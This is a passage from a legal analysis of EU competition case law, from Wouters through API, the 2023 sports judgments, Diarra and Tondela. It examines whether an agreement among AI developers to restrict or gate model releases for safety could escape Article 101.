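*Consiglio nazionale dei geologi v Autorità garante della concorrenza e del mercato* (2013), a European Court of Justice case, concerned professional fees. Italy had abolished compulsory minimum fees for the professions in 2006. The geologists' national council nevertheless adopted a code of conduct that called the official fee scales a legitimate reference point. The code also required each fee to be commensurate with the difficulty of the work, the geologist's knowledge and commitment, and "the dignity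 of the profession". The Italian competition authority thought the code would lead geologists to charge according to the scales.

The Court accepted the objective of giving clients guarantees about geologists' services, but it gave the geologists less deference on necessity than it had given the Dutch Bar. It could not tell from the file whether the dignity criterion was necessary for this objective, since the code already contained several criteria closely connected with quality. It left the matter to the Italian Council of State, which had to examine both the code's text and how the geologists' council applied it in practice.

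### Minimum haulage costs and road safety

The case closest to a safety agreement between competitors is the European Court of Justice's *API (Judgment)* (2014), about the price of road haulage in Italy. A 2005 reform had let hauliers and their customers bargain freely. Italy partly reversed it from 2008, and by the time of the dispute, customers with most written contracts had to pay the haulier at least the "minimum operating costs" of the journey. For a vehicle of up to 3.5 tonnes on a journey of 101 to 150 kilometres, the minimum was about €0.91 per kilometre. A haulier who received less could sue for the difference.

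The stated reason was road safety. The minimum was supposed to be the amount below which a haulier could not meet its legal safety obligations, presumably because a haulier that was paid less would be tempted to cut back on maintenance or rest. The Italian competition authority, oil companies, retail cooperatives and other users of haulage challenged the figures in an Italian court.

The law first invited associations of hauliers and customers to agree on the minimum costs. They did not, so in November 2011 the task fell to the Osservatorio, a ten-member committee that Italy had created by statute. A ministry decree published its figures. If the committee's decisions were acts of the state, there was no agreement between undertakings.

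The Court looked at who sat on the committee and how it worked. Eight of the ten members represented associations of hauliers and customers, as the decree appointing them expressly stated. Only two represented the state, and neither had a veto or a casting vote. The law mentioned road safety in vague terms and did nothing to prevent members from acting solely in the interests of their own trade. The Commission pointed to the minutes of a meeting where one member had opposed a proposal because of his association's interests. The state did not review the committee's figures or the criteria behind them.

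On these grounds the Court held that the Osservatorio was an association of undertakings. The Court gave much weight to its composition, but that alone would not have been decisive. In the 1990s the Court had twice accepted Italian haulage tariffs as state measures, the second time even though trade representatives were no longer in the minority on the committee that proposed them. In both cases the law set public-interest criteria and the state kept the final decision. The Court added in *API* that a committee's tariff can count as legislation if its members are independent experts required by law to consider the public interest and users' interests.

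A few officials or outside scientists on the board would therefore not turn an AI release consortium into a public authority. Neither would customers, who sat on the Osservatorio alongside the hauliers. The consortium would need something closer to delegated public power, under conditions that a later section sets out.

Article 101 binds undertakings, not legislatures, but Member States must not undermine it by making an unlawful agreement compulsory or handing economic decisions to private operators. The Court could therefore test the Italian law as if it were the committee's decision. It described the minimum costs as horizontal price-fixing (price-fixing between competitors), then turned to the exception.

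The Court said that road safety might be a legitimate objective but did not decide the point, because the defence failed anyway. It found the minimum costs unsuited to that objective in two respects.

First, the law referred to safety only "in a general manner" and did not establish a link between minimum costs and safer roads. Such a link is possible, but a haulier who earns more need not spend the extra money on safety.

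Second, the law was inconsistent, and the Court requires a measure to pursue its aim in a consistent and systematic way. If a price below the minimum made safe haulage impossible, it would do so on short journeys too. Yet the parties could negotiate the price freely for haulage of up to 100 kilometres a day, and associations could agree to depart from the minimum in particular sectors.

The Court also held that the measure went further than necessary. A haulier that charged less had no opportunity to prove that it complied with every safety rule. The EU also already had rules that addressed road safety directly, covering weekly working time, breaks, rest, night work and the roadworthiness of vehicles. The Court considered these rules more effective and less restrictive, and thought that rigorous compliance with them could ensure an appropriate level of safety.

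Much of this reasoning depends on the minimum price being a proxy for safety. Hauliers' costs are at best loosely related to accidents, whereas the anti-doping limit in *Meca-Medina* applied directly to the forbidden substance, nandrolone. A release agreement that holds back only models that give substantial help with making a biological weapon is more like the nandrolone limit. An agreement to release nothing for six months is more like the minimum price, because it would also stop a developer who could prove that its model was safe. Exempting the members' most profitable products would make such an agreement even harder to justify.

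The alternative of direct regulation is harder for developers to answer, because challengers could argue that existing AI legislation covers the danger and that complying with it is enough. The developers would then have to identify a risk that the legislation doesn't cover and show that their agreement reduces it. *API* gives no guidance on how much evidence they would need, because the Italian law offered no evidence.

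### How far the exception reached at the end of 2022

The last case in the series, *CHEZ Elektro Bulgaria AD v Yordan Kotsev* (2017), again concerned minimum prices. A Bulgarian lawyers' organisation had set a scale of minimum fees, and a court ordering one party to reimburse the other's legal fees could not go below it. According to the BAILII headnote of a 2024 judgment about the same rules, the objective at issue was the quality of lawyers' services. The European Court of Justice raised the possibility that the exception applied but said it lacked information about the overall context, so it left the outcome to the court in Sofia.

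By the end of 2022 many lawyers read these cases to mean that the exception could apply to any restriction of competition, including a restriction by object. The Court's wording supported this reading. The opening words of paragraph 97 of *Wouters*, repeated in *Meca-Medina*, covered any limit on the parties' freedom of action. In *API* the Court went further and applied the formula to a decision "which has the object or effect of restricting competition", words it repeated in *CHEZ*. In both of these later cases an association had fixed minimum prices, and price-fixing is a standard example of a restriction by object. If the exception could never apply to such restrictions, the Court would not have needed to consider it.

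The Commission had taken a similar approach. In its 2017 decision on the International Skating Union's rules, it treated the finding of a restriction by object as a factor in the proportionality assessment, not as a bar to it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, written by a lawyer who had represented the complainants against the federation. Similarly, under free movement law, Member States can in principle justify even price regulation by a legitimate objective.

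The reading was plausible, but it had less support in the case law than its popularity suggested. No restriction by object had ever passed the test. In *API* the Court expressly left open whether the exception could apply to horizontal price-fixing at all, because the safety argument failed anyway. In other cases, the Court analysed the accountants' training rules through their effects and described the geologists' code as one that "may have the effect" of restricting competition. In *Lupin* (2018), which concerned a patent settlement that kept a competitor off the market, the General Court held that the exception was not available because the agreement aimed at exclusion.

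In January 2024 the CJEU said that it had mentioned the exception in *CHEZ* only in case the Sofia court found a restriction by effect. Steve Weatherill, a scholar of EU law, called this a "shameless re-writing" in a comment published by Wolters Kluwer, because *CHEZ* had not distinguished between restrictions by object and by effect. He is right about the text of the judgment, although the Court had never confirmed the broader reading by upholding a price agreement.

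It was also unclear whether ordinary companies could use the exception. In its draft guidelines on agreements between companies to make their industries more sustainable, the Dutch competition authority did not rule this out, but it called the doctrine "still insufficiently clear". These agreements were the closest existing parallel to AI release agreements, because in both, competitors accept a common limit for the public's benefit.

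## The three judgments of December 2023

On 21 December 2023 the CJEU decided three sports cases, each in a Grand Chamber of fifteen judges. In all three it held that the Wouters exception does not cover restrictions by object. In two it also set out the duties of a private body that both competes in a market and decides who else may enter it. An AI release consortium that tested outsiders' models would be in that position.

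### The rules under attack

*European Superleague Company* (C-333/21) arose from an attempt by twelve leading clubs, six from England, three from Spain and three from Italy, to break away from official football. They set up a Spanish company to run a new international competition called the Super League, which would have 12 to 15 permanent members and other clubs that had to qualify. JP Morgan promised a loan of about €4 billion.

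FIFA, which governs football worldwide, and UEFA, its European counterpart, had rules against staging an international club competition without their approval. In January 2021 they announced that they would not recognise a closed league like the Superleague and would exclude any club or player that joined it from their own competitions. In April UEFA and the English, Spanish and Italian associations threatened to ban participating clubs from domestic football and said their players might be kept out of the national teams. The European Superleague Company sued FIFA and UEFA in Madrid, and the commercial court there referred the case to the CJEU. Twenty-two Member State governments submitted observations.

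In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the approval rules and the sanctions enforcing them restricted competition by object and abused a dominant position. It left the Madrid court to verify the facts and did not rule on the merits of the Super League.

The second case began in June 2014, when two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained to the European Commission about the rules of the International Skating Union (ISU). The ISU regulates speed skating and figure skating and organises the main international events in both. Under its 2014 rules, a skater who entered an event that the ISU or one of its members had not approved faced a lifetime ban from ISU competitions. One stated purpose of the rules was to protect the ISU's "economic and other interests". In 2016 the ISU removed that wording and introduced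 lighter penalties, starting with a warning, but it kept the lifetime ban as an option.

The Commission decided in December 2017 that the ISU's rules restricted competition by object. It imposed no fine but ordered the ISU to change them. The General Court upheld this finding in 2020, as did the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023) (C-124/21 P). Because this was an appeal rather than a preliminary ruling, the CJEU settled the case itself.

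The skaters also won on arbitration. The ISU's rules sent disputes over its decisions exclusively to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland. According to the official summary of the case, *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a court that can enforce EU competition law and refer questions to the CJEU must be able to review the arbitrators' awards. A release consortium that obliged developers to take complaints to private arbitrators would have to meet the same condition.

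*Royal Antwerp* (C-680/21) concerned quotas for "home-grown" players (Monti, 2024, *EU competition law after the Grand Chamber's December 2023 sports trilogy*). UEFA requires clubs in its competitions to include eight such players in a list of 25. A player counts as home-grown, whatever his nationality, if he trained for at least three years between the ages of 15 and 21 with his club or another club in the same national association. Four of the eight must have trained with the club that lists them. The Belgian football association adopted similar quotas for domestic competitions. A player and the Royal Antwerp club challenged the rules, lost before Belgian sports arbitrators, and asked a Brussels court to annul the award.

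According to its press release, the CJEU said that these quotas could have the object or effect of limiting how clubs compete for talented players, and left the Brussels court to decide which. That decision determines which defences the federations can use, even though the rules and their purpose are the same either way. If the quotas restrict competition only by effect, the federations may argue that they need them to encourage the training of young players, but must support this with convincing arguments and evidence. If the quotas restrict competition by object, the federations can rely only on the exemption in Article 101(3).

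These rulings apply well beyond sport, because the Court refused to give sport special treatment. Article 165 TFEU requires the EU to take account of the specific nature of sport, and Advocate General Rantos had read it as a guide to interpreting the competition rules. The Court held that Article 165 is not a provision of general application. A sport's characteristics may be relevant, but only within the ordinary conditions of Article 101. Monti agreed with the Court's refusal to follow Rantos but complained that the Court had left Article 165 with almost no function.

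Some treaty provisions do apply to all EU policies, and AI developers might hope to rely on one of them. Monti distinguishes the EU's duty to *integrate* environmental protection into all its policies from its weaker duty to *take into account* some other aims, including the protection of human health. He argues that the duty to integrate could change what counts as a restriction of competition. On his reading, an agreement to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks would fall under the weaker duty, so its health purpose would not have that effect.

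### The exception restated and its new limit

Paragraph 183 of the *Superleague* judgment restates the Wouters exception as three conditions:

1. One or more legitimate objectives in the public interest, which are not anticompetitive in themselves, justify the agreement or decision.
2. The specific means are genuinely necessary for those objectives.
3. Any inherent restrictive effect does not go beyond what is necessary, in particular by eliminating all competition.

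This is stricter than the 2002 test in Wouters. The Dutch Bar had to show only that it could reasonably have considered its ban necessary, whereas the Court now asks whether the means are genuinely necessary. The Court also placed the burden of proof on the association that made the rule. The new test also excludes rules that eliminate all competition, a limit very similar to the last condition of Article 101(3).

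The Court began the paragraph by referring to both agreements between undertakings and decisions by associations, then said that the exception applies "in particular" to the rules of professional and sporting associations. That wording does not exclude a group of companies, but the Court gave no example of companies successfully using the exception.

Under the new limit in paragraph 186, the exception does not apply to conduct harmful enough to have the restriction of competition as its object. A court must therefore classify the conduct first and may consider the exception only if it finds no restriction by object. If it finds one, the only defence is Article 101(3) (paragraph 187).

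Paragraphs 111 to 114 of the *International Skating Union* judgment repeat this almost word for word, and paragraph 115 of *Royal Antwerp* contains the same limit. The Court copied its text so closely that paragraph 113 of the skating judgment says the exception does not apply "either" to restrictions by object, although that judgment has no earlier exclusion. The word makes sense in *Superleague*, where paragraph 185 first excludes conduct that by its very nature infringes Article 102, the prohibition on abusing a dominant position.

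The Court gave two reasons for paragraph 186. First, legitimate objectives are not decisive when a court applies Article 101(1), and it cited judgments from 2006 and 2008 for this point. Second, Articles 101 and 102 must be interpreted consistently, so if the exception does not cover conduct that is abusive by nature, it should not cover agreements that are restrictive by nature either.

The ISU had refused to approve a planned event in Dubai and said that it was enforcing its ban on betting. On the ISU's appeal, the Court accepted that this might be a legitimate objective but held that it would be irrelevant even if the ISU proved it, because the ISU's rules restricted competition by object whatever the reasons for one refusal. An AI release consortium with the same kind of power could not save its rules by showing that it had once kept a dangerous model off the market.

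### Why the approval rules failed

In *Superleague*, the Court did not object to prior approval as such. It accepted that international football needs a common calendar and common rules, and that competitions should be based on sporting merit. FIFA and UEFA may therefore require prior approval for new competitions and punish clubs that ignore the requirement.

The Court objected that FIFA, UEFA and the ISU also sell competitions of their own. An organisation that licenses its competitors has a conflict of interest, because it can refuse a rival or impose conditions that favour its own product. The Court had dealt with this conflict in *MOTOE* (2008), a Greek case about motorcycle races, and in *OTOC*, where the Portuguese accountants' order approved the training courses that competed with its own.

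Such a power is acceptable only within a framework that prevents abuse. Taken together, the football and skating judgments require the following:

- The criteria for approval are transparent, clear and precise, and the organisation publishes them before it applies them.
- Outsiders face the same requirements as the organisation's own products. A requirement that is the same on paper still discriminates if an outsider, without the organisation's status or powers, would find it excessively difficult to meet.
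- The procedure is transparent, and its time limits do not keep rivals out of the market.
- Sanctions follow objective criteria and are proportionate to the nature, duration and seriousness of each infringement.
- Someone can effectively review the decisions.

According to the Madrid court, FIFA and UEFA had no such framework. They could decide whether any rival competition would exist and what format it would have. They could therefore deprive clubs, players and viewers of an innovative competition even if it respected every value of the sport. The CJEU considered this power harmful enough to be a restriction by object, which requires no evidence of its effects on the market.

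The ISU's rules are a better warning, because the ISU did publish requirements. In 2015 it issued a list of general, financial, technical, commercial, sporting and ethical conditions, and it allowed appeals to arbitrators. Applicants had to submit a business plan and a budget. Commercial organisers had to apply six months before the event, while the ISU's member national associations had to apply only three months ahead.

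These requirements did not control the ISU's decisions, because it could also accept or reject an application on the basis of its own "fundamental objectives". The General Court found that the rules had no verifiable link to any specific objective and left the ISU with discretion, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed. The ISU argued that a mere risk of misuse was not enough. The Court of Justice answered that rules without suitable limits restrict competition by object because they *can* be used to exclude a rival.

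AI developers could easily repeat this mistake. They might publish a detailed list of tests and then add that the consortium may withhold approval whenever release would be "contrary to safety". That clause would give the members the same discretion as the ISU.

A body with a proper framework is in a much better position, but it is not automatically safe. The framework removes the particular reason the Court found a restriction by object in the football and skating cases. A court would still have to examine the rest of the rules, using the method described in the next section, and then their effects. If it found that the rules restricted competition only by effect, the body could rely on the Wouters exception, and the framework's criteria would help show that the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

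Weatherill (2024) argues that UEFA may use its power to stop a closed competition, because it may defend a model based on sporting merit, but may not protect its own monopoly over competitions that follow that model. By the same reasoning, an AI release consortium might refuse an AI model that failed a published safety test, but could not refuse one that passed merely because a rival had built it.

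Good criteria remedy only the danger of unchecked power, not other harms such as price fixing. If AI developers agreed to limit output, a transparent and precise text would not remedy the harm, and it would make the limit easier to prove.

According to LexBlog, UEFA amended its approval rules in June 2022, before the judgment, and the Super League company dropped permanent membership from its plan. The dispute in Madrid concerned the older rules.

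### Abuse of a dominant position

*Superleague* also applied Article 102, which covers the conduct of a dominant firm, or of several firms that are dominant together, even without an agreement. FIFA and UEFA are the only organisers of international club competitions at world and European level. A rival could in theory start a competition outside their system, but the Court thought this impossible in practice because the two bodies controlled the clubs, the players and the other competitions those clubs and players entered.

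A dominant body infringes Article 102 merely by holding an approval power without the necessary framework. The Court considered the safeguards "all the more necessary" when the body has given itself the power instead of receiving it from a state. A private release consortium would be such a body if its members were dominant.

The Wouters exception cannot excuse this kind of abuse. A dominant firm may instead show that its conduct is objectively necessary, or that it produces efficiency gains that benefit consumers and outweigh the harm. The Court ruled out objective necessity for the FIFA and UEFA rules because they were discretionary.

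AI developers would have to consider Article 102 only if one of them was dominant or several were dominant together. Article 101 is the more immediate concern because it applies to agreements between firms even if none of them is dominant.

### Did the Court change the law?

The Court presented the new limit as existing law. In *Superleague* it said that the exclusion of abusive conduct was "implicitly but necessarily apparent" from *MOTOE*. For the exclusion of restrictions by object, it cited *OTOC*, *API* and *CHEZ*.

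None of those three judgments contains the limit, and the "object or effect" wording of *CHEZ* points the other way.

Weatherill criticised the Court in *Changing the law without admitting it*, published by Wolters Kluwer. Before December 2023, he argued, a rule that met the Wouters test escaped Article 101(1) whether or not it restricted competition by object or by effect. Now that question comes first. He agreed with Ben Van Rompuy, another scholar of EU sports law, that *MOTOE* does not support the Court's claim and that the earlier cases were inconsistent and incomplete. He thought the word "implicitly" revealed that the Court was changing the law.

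He contrasted this with *Keck* (1993), a free-movement case in which the Court openly said it was departing from its previous decisions. The only comparable example of concealment he could think of was *Ruiz Zambrano* (2011), where the Court attributed a new test for the rights of EU citizens to an earlier judgment that did not contain it. The title of Van den Bogaert and Van Rompuy (2025), *The New Testament for sports and EU competition law*, also suggests a new beginning.

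The skating litigation supports the critics. Both the Commission and the General Court found a restriction by object and still considered whether the exception applied. Neither would have had reason to do so if the exception were obviously unavailable. The CJEU dismissed this part of the General Court's reasoning as irrelevant to the result.

There is still a reasonable argument that the judgments were consistent with earlier case law. *Wouters* concerned restrictive effects, and the Court had never upheld a restriction by object under the exception. It had also held for years that a good purpose does not prevent a finding of restriction by object. On this view, it would be odd if the same purpose could then take the agreement outside the prohibition.

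That last argument is weaker than it looks. Classifying an agreement is separate from justifying it, since an agreement that restricts competition by object can still qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3). The older cases established that a legitimate purpose does not settle the classification, but they left open whether it could justify the agreement afterwards.

The Court therefore decided an open question against the most natural reading of its own words in *CHEZ*, which amounts to a change in the law. Monti likewise found that the judgments made significant changes, while also consolidating some trends.

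Critics also disagree with the limit itself. According to the Wolters Kluwer comment, Van Rompuy called it "a wholly unnecessary move". He would have treated a finding of restriction by object as one factor in judging proportionality, so that a very harmful rule would need a very strong justification. Monti, whom Weatherill also quotes, found the Court's position illogical and confusing. His criticism fits his account of *Wouters* as a way of bringing public policy into competition law, since that account gives no obvious reason to exclude a whole class of agreements.

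Weatherill was undecided. He suspected that some judges had come to see the exception as an unprincipled and unpredictable way around the competition rules. He also saw a possible parallel in free movement law, where a Member State cannot use the unwritten justifications of *Cassis de Dijon* to defend a discriminatory barrier. Restriction by object could play the same role in competition law as discrimination does in free movement law. The parallel makes the new limit look less arbitrary, although, as he acknowledged, discrimination is itself hard to define.

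Much now depends on how widely courts interpret "object". Challengers have a strong reason to describe a rule as a restriction by object, and the bodies that made it have an equally strong reason to deny this. A comment on EU Law Analysis warned that a wide interpretation would prevent sports bodies from even explaining the purpose of their rules, and cited *Royal Antwerp* as showing signs of this. *Can EU competition law save sports governance?* argues that more use of competition law may improve the governance of sport but may also subject it to ill-fitting rules. Safety rules for AI face the same risk, because the exemption that remains is designed mainly for economic benefits.

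### The first applications

The Court applied the new limit twice within five weeks. *Lietuvos notarų rūmai* (C-128/21), decided on 18 January 2024, concerned the Lithuanian chamber of notaries, which had agreed on how notaries should calculate their fees. The chamber justified the agreement by saying it wanted to ensure that notaries treated clients equally, to fill a gap in the regulations, and to protect notaries from unjustified liability by standardising their practice. It also feared that clients might be reluctant to pledge property without an established value.

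The CJEU left the final classification to the Lithuanian court but strongly suggested that this was price-fixing between competitors and therefore a restriction by object. It held that, if so, none of these objectives could justify the restriction under the Wouters exception. Some of them were reasonable aims for a professional body, so the new limit applies to more than obvious pretexts.

A week later the Court decided *Em akaunt BG* (C-438/22), about the minimum fees that a Bulgarian lawyers' organisation had set and that the Court had already considered in *CHEZ*. This time it held categorically that the fees were horizontal price-fixing, which no legitimate objective could justify outside Article 101(3). The Court also explained away the passage in *CHEZ* that had mentioned the exception, which led Weatherill to accuse it of rewriting its own judgment.

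Two different chambers decided these cases. The judges who drafted the judgments, Arabadjiev and Wahl, had both sat in the Grand Chamber for *Superleague* in December. The new limit evidently had support from judges other than the one who drafted *Superleague*.

The lawyers and notaries were easy to condemn because they were setting their own prices. In his comment for Wolters Kluwer, Weatherill contrasted them with FIFA, which gains no comparable direct benefit when it regulates the fees of players' agents. He thought this difference might help FIFA avoid a finding of restriction by object in the agent cases then pending, which the Court decided in 2026. Companies that agree to delay their own products fall somewhere between these examples. They do not fix a price, but each benefits directly when its rivals also delay theirs.

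In *Diarra* (C-650/22, 2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the limit to an agreement that did not fix prices. Lassana Diarra, a French footballer, was in a dispute with his Russian club, Lokomotiv Moscow. Under FIFA's rules, a player who ended his contract without just cause owed his old club compensation, and any club that hired him was jointly liable for it. The new club could also be banned from registering other players. While the dispute lasted, the player could not obtain the certificate he needed to move to a club in another country.

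Any club interested in such a player therefore had good reason not to sign him. On 4 October 2024 the Court held that these rules restricted competition between clubs by object, because recruiting players is one of the main ways in which clubs compete. The rules could not qualify for the Wouters exception, even though FIFA wanted to keep contracts and teams stable.

In *Diarra* the Court also gave a fuller reason for the limit, which is that restrictions by object harm competition too much to be a proportionate means of pursuing a legitimate objective. This explanation is better than those of December 2023 because it relies on the exception's own proportionality requirement rather than on a doubtful reading of *MOTOE* or *CHEZ*.

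But it does not fully answer Van Rompuy. A court assessing proportionality normally compares the harm a measure does with the importance of its aim and asks whether a milder measure would work. A court that finds a restriction by object has examined only the harm. The assumption that the harm is always too great is plausible for lawyers' fees or football contracts, where a professional body usually has other ways to protect quality or stability, but much less plausible for an agreement that might prevent a catastrophe. If a judge classified an AI release agreement as a restriction by object, the judge could not use the Wouters exception to weigh the lives the agreement might save. The developers would have to present those lives as a benefit that meets the conditions of Article 101(3).

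## When an agreement restricts competition by object

On 30 April 2026, the CJEU ruled in *Tondela* on the Portuguese football clubs' hiring pact and explained in detail how to decide whether an agreement restricts competition by object. The answer determines whether the Wouters exception is available at all.

### Content, context and aims

The CJEU interprets the concept of restriction by object strictly. To decide whether an agreement is harmful enough to qualify, a court examines its content, its economic and legal context, and its objectives (paragraph 43).

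The *content* is what the firms have promised one another. The court asks whether those promises have the features of a type of coordination known to be harmful. The *context* includes the nature of the products and how the market is structured and actually works. The *objectives* are the agreement's objective aims regarding competition. The firms' private intentions are not decisive, so an agreement may restrict competition by object even if they never meant it to. A court can infer an anticompetitive aim from the terms alone.

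A court can examine an agreement's context without examining its effects. If two bakers in distant towns agree on the price of bread, they probably never competed for the same customers, so there may be no competition for their agreement to restrict. A court can establish that without finding out whether bread became more expensive. The CJEU held that a court need not consider effects at this stage, whether harmful or beneficial.

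A court that finds a restriction by object must give precise reasons. In *Tondela*, the CJEU required the same of a court that relies on context to find no such restriction (paragraph 77).

### How closely a court examines the context

The depth of the examination depends on the type of conduct (paragraphs 40 to 49). The most harmful types are mainly cartels in which competitors fix prices, limit production capacity or divide up customers, and they tend to raise prices or reduce supply. In such cases, a court may examine only the context strictly necessary to establish a restriction by object.

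Less obviously harmful conduct can also restrict competition by object, but only if it has a "manifest anticompetitive rationale". The CJEU gave certain decisions by associations as an example. The court must examine the context of such conduct in depth, including any relevant regulation and institutions of the sector, so firms have much more opportunity to explain why their market is unusual than they do when the conduct is obviously harmful.

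The judgment places agreements that exclude rivals on both sides of this line. Paragraph 41 mentions them among the less obviously harmful types, while paragraph 47 lists the exclusion of potential competitors alongside market sharing, for which a brief examination is enough. The Court does not explain the difference. Perhaps it meant to distinguish firms that divide a market by keeping out of each other's territory from firms that jointly shut out a third company. Until the Court clarifies this, firms whose agreement could keep a rival off the market should expect an authority to argue for the brief examination.

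Context can affect whether even the most harmful types of conduct restrict competition by object. Some coordination does so only in particular market conditions, and unusual circumstances can show that conduct which normally restricts competition by object is not harmful enough to qualify in a given case (paragraph 49).

### The Portuguese clubs' pact

When the Portuguese league suspended its season on 12 March 2020, ten fixtures remained in each of its two divisions. The season was due to end on 30 June, when many players' contracts also expired. The league began negotiating with the players' union. By 7 April the union had accepted that contracts should run until the season actually ended, but the two sides had not agreed on pay cuts. The first-division clubs made their pact that day. It covered players who ended their contracts because of the pandemic or because of the longer season.

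The Portuguese competition authority later fined the clubs and the league about €11.3 million, according to *Moving the goalposts*, the law firm Ashurst's analysis of the judgment. The European Commission supported the authority before the CJEU, arguing that the pact restricted competition by object whatever the economic context, and that the clubs had tried to use market power over their employees in a crisis. The timing gives this suspicion some support, because a player who left rather than accept a pay cut could not have joined another Portuguese professional club.

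The pact was a *no-poach agreement*, in which employers promise not to hire each other's workers. Firms compete for resources as well as customers, and a football club's most important resource is good players. The treaty lists agreements to share "sources of supply" among those it prohibits. The CJEU considered no-poach agreements equivalent, because they divide the available players among the clubs, and players may not end up where they would be most useful. They also weaken players' bargaining power, even with their current club, and so may indirectly hold down wages (paragraphs 53 to 55).

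Judged by its content alone, the pact looked like a restriction by object. The CJEU held that content was not enough and also considered the context. Some of that context counted against the clubs. They had made the pact themselves, so it was not like the rules that a sports federation adopts as part of its regulatory task, and they had cooperated instead of facing the risks of competition. It counted somewhat in their favour that the league's president had attended the meeting and that the league appeared to have endorsed the result.

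Other points favoured the clubs. A football club cannot compete without opponents, and a league table means little if the teams change substantially before the last matches. Federations may therefore try to keep squads fairly stable during the season, for example by forbidding players to end their contracts mid-season. The pandemic had disrupted this stability. Players who became free could have joined a rival for the remaining matches, and a rich club could have strengthened its team while weakening its competitors (paragraphs 73 and 82).

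The CJEU held that a crisis does not justify an exception to Article 101(1), but that the Portuguese court had to consider the pandemic because it changed how competition in football worked. White & Case's *Offside on hiring*, another law firm's analysis, adds that the pact lasted only until the season ended and left players free to move to foreign clubs.

Part of this reasoning does not closely match the facts. The CJEU worried about players whose contracts would expire on 30 June, but the announced pact covered only players who ended their contracts themselves. The union accepted an extension of expiring contracts on the day of the pact, and in June it and the league wrote the extension into their collective agreement for the first division. The Portuguese court will have to decide how much of the danger remained for the pact to prevent.

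The CJEU answered that that court must treat the pact as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context reveals specific reasons not to (paragraph 89). The two law firms read this differently. Ashurst thinks the CJEU suggested that a finding of restriction by object was unlikely, whereas White & Case describe such a finding as the default, with only a narrow exception. The wording supports White & Case, though the CJEU devoted far more of its judgment to the reasons for departing from the default than to the default itself.

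The judgment also leaves open how the law would treat a similar pact that no association had endorsed. Ashurst thinks such a pact might be more likely to be found a restriction by object and less likely to qualify for the Wouters exception. A related case, C-324/25, concerns Lithuanian basketball clubs that agreed not to pay their players' salaries during the pandemic. They will probably find it harder to argue that their agreement made competition between them work better.

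### Aims that favour competition and aims that are neutral

Paragraphs 86 and 87 of *Tondela* matter most for agreements with a good purpose. The CJEU held that the Portuguese court could find that the pact aimed both to restrict competition for players and to keep squads stable so that the clubs could compete fairly on the pitch. The Court considered the second aim objectively favourable to competition.

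The Portuguese authority and the Commission had objected to giving weight to an aim that favours competition. The CJEU answered that the situation was "fundamentally different" from one in which an agreement combines an anticompetitive aim with others that may be legitimate but are neutral for competition. An aim that favours competition can therefore count against a finding of restriction by object, but a legitimate aim that is neutral for competition cannot rebut such a finding.

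The distinction arises because a court at this stage asks only how harmful the agreement is to competition. That harm may be smaller than it first appeared if the agreement also makes competition work better, but benefits such as saving lives or protecting a forest don't reduce it, however large they are.

Suppose three ferry companies serving the same crossing agree, after an accident, not to sail when the wind exceeds a certain speed. Passenger safety is a legitimate aim, but it is neutral for competition, so it does not help them here. They could still argue that the rule cancels only a handful of sailings a year and leaves them free to compete on fares, timetables and comfort. A court would have to consider that argument because it concerns how much competition the agreement removes.

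Now suppose the companies agree to accept each other's return tickets. Passengers no longer have to go home with the company that brought them, and a newcomer with only two sailings a day can attract customers who would otherwise avoid it. Making it easier to switch companies is an aim that favours competition, but it would do little to defend the companies if they also agreed on fares at the same meeting.

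The wind limit becomes harder to classify if the companies instead defend it as a way to keep competition fair. They might argue that without it, a reckless company could sail in a gale and pick up the passengers its careful rivals had left behind, so the rivals would have to take the same risk or lose business. AI developers who wanted to end a race to release new models might make a similar argument.

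The ferry companies somewhat resemble the football clubs, who also wanted to stop rivals from winning in the wrong way. But a league needs fairly stable teams to produce a meaningful result, whereas ferries can compete without a wind limit. On this view, the limit removes one way of competing without making another possible, and its aim remains neutral towards competition. The companies would have a better case if they could prove that passengers cannot judge the danger, so that careful operators lose customers to reckless ones and the market fails to reward quality. In *Tondela*, the Court did not say whether correcting such a failure counts as favouring competition, and it relied so heavily on the peculiarities of football that it would be unwise to assume so.

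### The objection that benign cartels escape

*Tondela Ruling* (2026), published on a Spanish commercial law blog on the day of the judgment, summarises the result as a prohibition of cartels except benign ones. It finds no basis in Article 101(1) for ranking conduct by harmfulness, and calls it "shameful" to make authorities place every agreement on such a scale. It also objects to separating boycotts from cartels. It argues that firms rarely have a reason to boycott a company unless it has refused to join their cartel or has broken the cartel's terms, so a boycott is a way of enforcing a cartel.

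The critic is also unconvinced that football clubs must restrict competition to keep a league balanced. That idea comes from North America, where leagues use salary caps and similar limits. European leagues have fewer restrictions and, the critic argues, are both more competitive and more attractive to the public.

For difficult cases, *Tondela Ruling* proposes the simpler question of whether the agreement gave the competitors market power they did not have before. The Portuguese clubs' agreement probably did, at least over players who wanted to stay in the country. The critic accepts that benign cartels exist and at one point places them outside Article 101(1), but expects the Court eventually to leave them to the exemption in Article 101(3).

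The criticism overstates what the ruling allows. Paragraph 86 helps only agreements that improve competition itself, so a cartel that is benign because it protects jobs or public health cannot rely on it. The CJEU also required specific reasons based on an analysis of competition. But the objection to the ranking is good, because the Court put the exclusion of rivals in two places on its own scale and never said where no-poach agreements belong. It compared them to sharing sources of supply, which suggests that a brief examination of context is enough, although its own examination took more than twenty paragraphs.

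### Agreements to produce less or to improve less

The leading case on output limits shows that having a good reason for them helps little. In the 1990s Ireland had more slaughterhouse capacity than its beef industry needed. A 1998 study commissioned jointly by the government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six. A ministerial task force reached a similar conclusion and recommended that the industry create a compensation fund. In 2002 the ten main processors, which had about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the reduction.

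The plan would have cut processing capacity by about 25%, or 420,000 cattle a year. Processors that stayed in the industry would pay others to leave, funding the payments with a levy of €2 on each animal up to their usual volume and €11 on each animal above it. Those leaving would promise to close their plants, not to use the land for beef processing for five years, and not to compete in Ireland for two years.

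BIDS argued that the plan was meant to make the industry more competitive and would not reduce total output, because the remaining plants could meet demand. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object. It considered the wish to overcome a crisis irrelevant under Article 101(1), even if the processors did not intend to restrict competition. Such reasons could count only towards an exemption under Article 101(3) (paragraph 21).

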